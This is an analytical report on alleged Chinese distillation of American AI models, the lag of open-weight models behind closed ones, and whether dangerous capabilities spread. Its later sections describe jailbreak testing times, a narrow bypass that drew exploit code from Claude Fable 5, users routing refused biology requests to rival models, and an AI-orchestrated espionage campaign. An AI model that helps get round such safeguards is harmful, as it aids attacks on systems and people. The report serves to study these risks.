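In an invented example, a model needs an average of 100 attempts for each success before the teacher's help and four afterwards. These rates show how both sides can be partly right. The teacher's solutions cut the compute needed for each success by a factor of 25 at the start. That saving shrinks as training raises the success rate anyway, and it doesn't measure how much compute everything that follows requires.

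According to Millidge, the harder part of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is usually building varied practice tasks, stopping the model from earning rewards by cheating, and dealing with unreliable checks, rather than getting the model's first successes. A collection of Claude's answers doesn't solve those problems, although Claude could help a company's engineers write the tasks.

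### What R1-Zero proves

Millidge's best example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its success shows that a follower can teach a model to reason without someone else's reasoning traces.

R1-Zero doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done if closed models had never existed. It started from V3's base model, whose pre-training data may have included ChatGPT's answers from the web, and the three agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models for V3 as well. Microsoft also set out to develop reasoning from scratch in a more recent model, but Millidge doubts that it removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because these traces are now all over the internet.

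R1-Zero also trained on problems that a program can easily check. The campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and tool use, where a task may take hundreds of steps and partial success is hard to score. Lambert said in February that Claude's skill as an agent made it a more valuable teacher than earlier versions. He expected that advantage to fade within months as other models caught up. No public equivalent of R1-Zero shows how far a company can get on its own with long agent tasks.

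In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and in August he again described the samples as very few. Anthropic's September report attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If that figure is right, he can no longer support his conclusion by pointing to a small sample, though his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the sample's size.

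### Could the followers replace the data?

Both sides agree that American developers pay people for much of their specialised data. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes American companies as distilling from humans, and Chinese companies as distilling from the American ones.

China has no comparable industry. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, agrees that China lacks such an industry. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found their work poor. But Xu concludes that ending distillation would be only "a temporary setback for some labs", because a data industry needs little capital or rare technology and would appear once there was demand. Millidge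 also thinks China has enough experts to do the work.

The disagreement is therefore about how long Chinese vendors would have needed to reach American quality without distillation. If they needed six months, distillation would have saved their customers about six months of waiting, plus the difference in price. If they needed three years, CNAS would be much closer to the truth. Neither CNAS nor Xu gives an estimate.

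Xu argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they lack data, while laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo, can use data from their parents' other businesses. That explanation is now in doubt, because Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all and Xiaomi of a smaller one. Perhaps these companies need Claude's text more than Xu thought. Or perhaps they can manage without it and use it because it is cheap, in which case losing access would do them little harm.

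### Does taking more produce a better model?

The heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's February report seems to have had a weaker model than a company that used it much less, according to *AI-assisted annotations*, ziyunli's personal notes on the report. MiniMax accounted for 81 percent of the reported exchanges, but its M2.5 model ranked 74th on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges, and its K2.5 scored 96.1 on the 2025 AIME. One might expect the reverse if distillation were the core of these companies' strategy.

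This comparison can't support a general rule. It matches one company's popularity ranking with another's math score, and M2.5 has 229 billion parameters while K2.5 has a trillion. MiniMax had also concentrated on agentic coding, which neither measure tests well. No one can tell which of the exchanges Anthropic counted came early enough to influence either model.

The pattern also disappears in Anthropic's later figures. Between May and July, Moonshot allegedly took almost seven times as many exchanges as in the February count, and its next model, K3, was the strongest open-weight model at its release. That doesn't show that the extra exchanges caused the improvement. A company with more money can buy more tokens and more chips, so volume and quality could rise together even if distillation had no effect.

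### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report from the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Within a week, Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between routes of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that he didn't explain how the government knew.

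U.S. agencies repeated the claim in their September advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies list Fable 5 as a source for K3 and GPT-4o as a source for the earlier K2. CyberScoop counts 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly drew on for K2 and K3.

Lambert thinks the dates left Moonshot little time to distill Fable for K3. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, the safety report that accompanies a release, on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. The window may have been even shorter, since the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-June to bar foreign nationals from the model, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Moonshot was already barred as a Chinese company and allegedly used false accounts, so the order's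 effect on Moonshot depends on how strictly Anthropic could enforce it. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator, ChrisGPT, who claimed that Moonshot was testing K3 internally by April or May. If confirmed, that would nearly settle the question, but he offered no evidence.

Thirty-seven days is short but not impossibly so. Olmo 3's developers needed about nine days for all their training after the base model, although K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is almost 90 times as large. The order of the training stages is a bigger obstacle. SFT normally comes before reinforcement learning, so Moonshot would have had to repeat expensive later steps or add Fable's answers at the end. But Moonshot reportedly used on-policy distillation of specialist models for K3, so it could have trained one late specialist on Fable's answers and left the others alone. That is speculation, and it would mean Fable contributed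 to one skill and was not the source of K3's general ability.

Other evidence connects K3 with Claude but not with Fable in particular. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. But distilling Opus would have the same effect as distilling Fable, and training on Claude transcripts from the web could too. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus, which had been available for longer, but not Fable.

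So Lambert could be right about Fable even if older Claude models contributed a good deal to K3. Kratsios's wording is also consistent with both accounts. He said Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even of a small late experiment that barely changed the model.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. If this is true, some of the progress he attributes to Fable may have come from better hardware.

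### Why outsiders cannot settle it

Publishing K3's weights couldn't resolve the dispute, because weights don't show which text changed them or when. Comparing test scores doesn't help much either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. That pattern would appear if science and coding are easier to copy through distillation, but also if Chinese labs used their scarce chips on skills that customers pay for.

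The history of the gap is just as ambiguous. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a US policy group in October 2026, uses Epoch AI's index of combined test scores to estimate that the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that Anthropic has described in detail. This counts somewhat against the idea that those campaigns closed the gap, but earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American companies were also speeding up. SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't prove that distillation caused it.

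CNAS describes an experiment that would measure the effect directly, in which a developer trains the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders can't run it because they lack the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies' servers. CNAS puts the cost of such training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites an Epoch AI projection that it will pass $1 billion by 2027.

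Leaving the data out would also overstate what a follower gained, since a real company would have used something else. A third run could replace Claude's answers with the best substitute the company could have obtained in the same time, such as paid experts' solutions or answers from an open-weight model. All three models would then need full reinforcement learning, because an early advantage might shrink or grow during it. The developer could keep training the third model until it matched the first. The extra weeks and chips this took would be what distillation had saved.

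A partial version would cost much less. If the distilled data entered only after pre-training, the runs could share one base model, which is the most expensive part. Alibaba or Moonshot could do this with their own records but have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could do some of it too, because it says it has identified the exchanges and Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models. Without Alibaba's private data and practice tasks, Anthropic would learn only how much Claude's answers improve Qwen at the start of post-training. The dispute with Lambert and Millidge is about how much of that improvement remains at the end.

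## Building an equal model without querying the original

A developer can learn a lot from a closed model without querying it. The model's release shows that its capabilities are achievable, so rivals can commit people and chips to research they might otherwise have considered too risky. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, named for the barrier that other runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did.

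The rivals still have to find the method, but they can get clues from published papers, from researchers who talk to each other and change employers, and from the product's behaviour. For example, OpenAI's customers can't read its models' reasoning traces, but they can tell from their bills that the models write at length before answering.

The clearest example comes from biology. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but at first DeepMind described only the general design. A small team of academics, who had no access to the program, knew roughly which components it used but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which they published on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read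 the two programs' scores off a chart and got 80.3 percent for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. A general description was therefore enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

Language models followed a similar course after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that OpenAI's direction was already visible from an earlier paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and from the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview, and several other developers also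 had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method, but adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

R1 is a weaker example than RoseTTAFold because of disputed allegations that DeepSeek also distilled American models. Epoch AI also doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply learn from the leaders what works. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their methods along with their weights.

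Leading developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that improvements in training now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Keeping a model behind an API has no effect on this kind of spread.

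### The falling price of a fixed capability

Pilz and colleagues also explain how capabilities would spread even if every company spent the same amount each year. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training. The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

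These improvements have an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance each year, and a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can buy. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual all want to train a model with capability X. The large company does so first. After further improvements, the medium-sized company can afford X too, and eventually so can the individual. But the large company benefits from the same improvements, so by then it has a better model.

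In the basic version of the model, the leader keeps its advantage. The advantage grows if the leader increases its spending faster than everyone else or keeps its best methods secret. It shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve them much.

A simple formula describes the access effect. If a capability costs C0 to train when it first appears, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it costs

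C(t) = C0 · g^(−t)

GPT-3 gives one estimate of g. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train it in 2020. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3. The same year, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original price. A tenfold fall in two years makes g the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Pilz and colleagues also report that the price of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which makes g about 3.8.

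The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports a more recent figure, Moonshot's own claim that K3's new design uses compute and data about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which was a year older. That figure covers only algorithms. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives a g of 3.5.

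At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, would cost

$100 million / 3.5 = $28.6 million after one year

$100 million / 3.5² = $8.2 million after two years

$100 million / 3.5³ = $2.3 million after three years

A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the model once g^t reaches 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 3.5 = 1.84 years, or 22 months

The other two estimates put the wait at 24 months using GPT-3's rate and 21 months using the image classifier's. If chips did not get cheaper and only Moonshot's factor of 2.5 applied, the wait would be 30 months.

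Other comparisons give very different answers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute that Epoch guesses OpenAI used for o1. If a tenfold fall in 4.3 months continued for a year, g would be more than 600, which is implausible. The guess about o1 may be wrong, and reasoning was an unusually large advance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) identifies a more general problem with the usual estimates, which ignore how an algorithm's savings may depend on the size of the training run. If a method saves more compute in large runs, as Epoch AI says the Transformer architecture does, a small follower gains less from it than the leader and has to wait longer to match the leader's model.

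Followers catch up much sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, a score of 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines test scores. Its compute estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much compute as OpenAI. At Moonshot's rate of 2.5-fold a year, better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.5 between the two releases. Distillation and training aimed at the benchmarks may each explain part of the difference. Epoch AI also labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

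### Measuring the lag

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. In an earlier analysis, it had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

The two figures don't show that the lag is growing, because Epoch AI revises its scores as new results come in. The earlier analysis compared its 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but the later one puts those two models less than 3 points apart. Individual scores are also uncertain. The range for GPT-5, 146 to 158, is wider than the gap between open and closed models.

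Cloutier and colleagues claim that the lag is shrinking quickly. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo launched. In the second, an updated R1 matched o1 after 8.5 months. In the third, which is about agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that each generation takes half as long to match as the one before.

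The pattern is based on three cases, and it changes with the choice of starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agent benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. The lag also depends on what counts as a match. The original R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, but Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months because they measure the time until an open-weight model matched o1-preview on their combined score.

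The leaders have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average time between leading releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each catch-up time by the release interval gives about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, so by that measure the followers haven't got any closer.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the WeirdML benchmark team, finds that open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones since R1 came out in January 2025. It uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on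 those with private questions.

The researchers suspect that some developers train on public test questions or very similar tasks, which inflates their models' scores. But the private test result may exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can introduce faults that lower the scores. The researchers still expect the lag to be larger on real work than on any benchmark, because the big closed developers get more feedback from business customers.

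A single index can easily mislead about how far open-weight models lag. Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the hosting company Doubleword, found in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis had been shrinking steadily since 2024. Extending that trend gave a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. But across 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

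The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot seemed to have almost caught up with Claude Fable 5 when it announced Kimi K3, 37 days after Fable came out. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

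Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) objected to the selection because 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks and none tested long documents, advanced mathematics, or dangerous skills in cybersecurity or biology.

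Independent tests found K3 strong in some areas and far behind in others. It came first in a comparison of front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, with a rating of 1,679 against Fable's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. FrontierMath's questions are private, so this fits the pattern of larger gaps on private tests. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions, which could have raised its own models' scores but doesn't explain Anthropic's.

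The choice of yardstick moved K3's lag from about six weeks to six months:

| Yardstick | K3's lag behind American models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, comparing fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| scaling01's estimate of K3's ECI, compared with the nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01's estimated ECI, comparing fitted trends | 6.1 months |

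The two indexes differ in how they combine results. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. The ECI uses a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and then finds the ability level that best explains an AI model's scores. Scaling01 calculated K3's ECI from preliminary results, so the lower two rows don't come from Epoch AI.

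The choice of release date matters when the lag is short. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* dates K3's release to 27 July, 11 days after Moonshot's announcement. Counting from the later date would lengthen the shortest lag estimates by about 25%.

Good scores also don't guarantee that people will find a model as useful as its competitors. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 scored higher than Fable on their own set of agent benchmarks, but that SemiAnalysis' staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's published results used its maximum effort setting, which usually takes many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and his best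 guess was six.

American and Chinese developers both tend to publish flattering results. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

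Unreleased models make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which scaling01 thinks Fable was distilled from, by 24 February 2026, more than three months before Fable came out. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable's release. If K3 did equal Fable, counting from that date would raise its lag from 37 days to 151. But Moonshot may also have held K3 back, and only the difference between the two delays affects the comparison. Cloutier and colleagues add that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it.

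All these figures measure how long ago a closed model had the ability that an open-weight model has now. Someone deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it. Scaling01 extended the ECI trends and estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of 7.1 to 10.6. For Chinese developers as a group, the central estimate was 11 months. These forecasts assume that past trends continue, and they rely on a converted score for Mythos Preview because Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for it.

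### What a lag of four months means

A lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless one knows how fast the leaders are improving. A common way to measure progress is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. According to scaling01, the leading models' time horizon in software engineering doubles about every four months. If the follower improves at the same rate but L months later, its time horizon as a share of the leader's is

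2^(−L/4)

With a lag of four months, the exponent is −1 and the share is one half, so when the leader can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the follower can complete tasks that take eight hours.

| Lag | Follower's time horizon as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 35% |
| 9 months | 21% |

The length of tasks open-weight models can handle, relative to the leaders, depends heavily on which estimate of their lag is right. If they are four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, they handle tasks half as long as the leaders do. If they are nine months behind, the middle of the range for private benchmarks, they handle tasks about a fifth as long.

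The share also depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons doubled only every eight months, a follower four months behind would have 71 percent of the leader's time horizon. If progress accelerates while the lag stays at four months, the follower falls further behind in ability.

The conversion works best with a lag measured in time horizons, but few such measurements exist for open-weight models. According to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for a November 2025 version of Kimi K2, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than eight months earlier.

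A company choosing a coding agent cares about the follower's share because it can buy the better model instead. Someone who wants to do one particular task cares only about when an available model becomes good enough to do it. If the task takes a person eight hours, the follower in the example can do it as well as the leader could four months earlier, and it keeps that ability when the leader advances to 16-hour tasks.

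### If nobody could distill

If providers blocked every unauthorised query, trailing developers could no longer train their models on outputs from Claude and GPT. They could still read papers, hire people from the leading companies and buy computing power that gets cheaper each year. They would probably fall further behind, though nobody has measured by how much.

The cost formula gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation saves a follower several times the compute. If the saving is threefold and costs fall by a factor of 3.5 a year, a follower that lost it would have to wait

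ln 3 / ln 3.5 = 0.88 years, or about 10.5 months

before the same budget bought the same model. With a fivefold saving, the wait would be about 15 months. Both figures are probably too high, because the follower would find substitutes for the closed model's answers. The formula also predicted a much longer lag than the one that analysts have measured.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on developers' business decisions as well as their ability. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta moved from publishing the weights of its Llama models to offering Muse Spark only through an API. If Moonshot did the same with its next model, the public would wait longer for the weights and the measured lag could grow, even though Moonshot and its customers would have the capability just as soon.

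Pilz and colleagues see the time before a dangerous capability spreads as a chance to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biology, where a defender with the better model may still fail to find a cure for what an attacker has designed.

How long that period lasts may depend more on access to computing power than on access to closed models. Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips while American companies are building enormous data centres. It is less sure about the longer term, when China may make more of its own advanced chips.

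## Whether dangerous capabilities get out too

The case for keeping a model behind an API rests mostly on a few capabilities, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. In 2025 they began completing cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience, while two years earlier they could complete only tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience.

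A model that catches up four months later at writing websites does little harm, but when the capability is dangerous, those four months may be all the time defenders have to prepare. One determined user may be enough to cause damage, and could defeat a closed model's safeguards or switch to a copy or a rival model with weaker ones.

### What a jailbreak gives

Someone who jailbreaks a closed model gets answers to their questions, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider may therefore have a log of the exchange, can ban the account and can change the safeguards for every user at once. But it can't take back an answer, so a user who got a working attack program still has it after losing the account.

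Jailbreaks differ in how much harm they can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. It proposes rating a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what the user could do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first measure if a freely downloadable model would provide the same thing. The same jailbreak of a closed model therefore matters less as open-weight models improve.

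### How long safeguards last against experts

AISI reports that its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but that some systems now take them much longer. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave these approximate times:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) |
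| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies calls time a rough measure. His colleagues look for attacks every day, so a novice might need far longer. But in one of the ten-minute cases, the testers used an attack that was already public, which a novice could have found too.

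More capable models aren't automatically much harder to jailbreak. AISI and the company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which people attacked many models. The models' scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful exchanges. Companies have concentrated that investment on biological misuse, which is why jailbreaking a model can take hours for biology and minutes for other subjects.

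Anthropic makes unusually strong claims for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the company, the US government, AISI and outside firms spent thousands of hours testing the model before its release in June 2026. By 30 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to catch the people who use them, which is partly why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

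Researchers at Amazon found a much narrower bypass that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In response, the US government barred foreign nationals on 12 June from using Fable and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July.

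In Anthropic's tests, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

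The suspension shows how much control a provider keeps over a model on its own servers. A similar order could not have recalled weights people had already downloaded. The suspension also weakens the claim that Moonshot relied on Fable for Kimi K3, because customers could use Fable on only about 18 of the 37 days before Moonshot announced K3.

### Misuse that Anthropic caught

When safeguards fail, the provider can still detect misuse through monitoring. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which Claude carried out much of the hacking with little human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified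 them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The bans came too late for some of the victims. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing with Claude and stop it. No developer could have done that if the group had run downloaded weights on its own machines. Nobody outside the hacking groups knows how many similar campaigns Anthropic has missed.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. By September 2026, it had seen GTG-1002's methods spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and free software now reproduces much of them. Revocation can also be slow when an attacker uses someone else's account, as when one criminal used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

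In Anthropic's biology cases, blocked users found other models. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The developer had set up the platform to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer regained access within days.

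In another case, a researcher studying bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave limited and mostly clerical help. The safeguards kept the most capable models from being used in the research but did not stop it.

The classifiers also let some dual-use research through by design. They target known weapons that a novice might try to make, and they mostly didn't block two researchers who were studying or redesigning toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic concludes that it can't judge such requests reliably without knowing who is asking, which resellers hide.

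### Whether a copy keeps its teacher's safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that illicit distillation could spread dangerous capabilities without safeguards, because the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" those of the original. It presented no test of this claim.

A student model never receives the provider's filters and monitoring, so that part of the argument needs no test. Trained refusals may carry over. A student learns to refuse if its training data contains refusals, as the models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 did. Someone who collects Claude's answers about coding will collect few refusals but can still train the student to refuse afterwards, so whether the student refuses depends on what its developer wants.

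CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released on 16 June 2026. Anthropic accuses the company of training its GLM models on Claude's reasoning. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

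These results don't show that distillation removed any safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without added filters, because people would normally run them that way. The filters alone might account for the difference. CAISI also had no version of GLM-5.2 trained without Claude's answers for comparison. GLM-5.2 refuses many openly malicious requests, so Zhipu must have either preserved some of a teacher model's refusal behavior or trained GLM-5.2 separately to refuse.

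Those refusals offer limited protection, because anyone who runs the weights can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. But publishing the weights is a more important cause of lost safeguards than distillation, because people can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including one that wasn't distilled from a closed model.

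Anthropic also reports, based on unpublished research, that training on a frontier model's outputs can increase a student model's dangerous capabilities even when those outputs contain little about dangerous subjects.

### The lag in cyber attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

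AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows which earlier closed model each open-weight model matched.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
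| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
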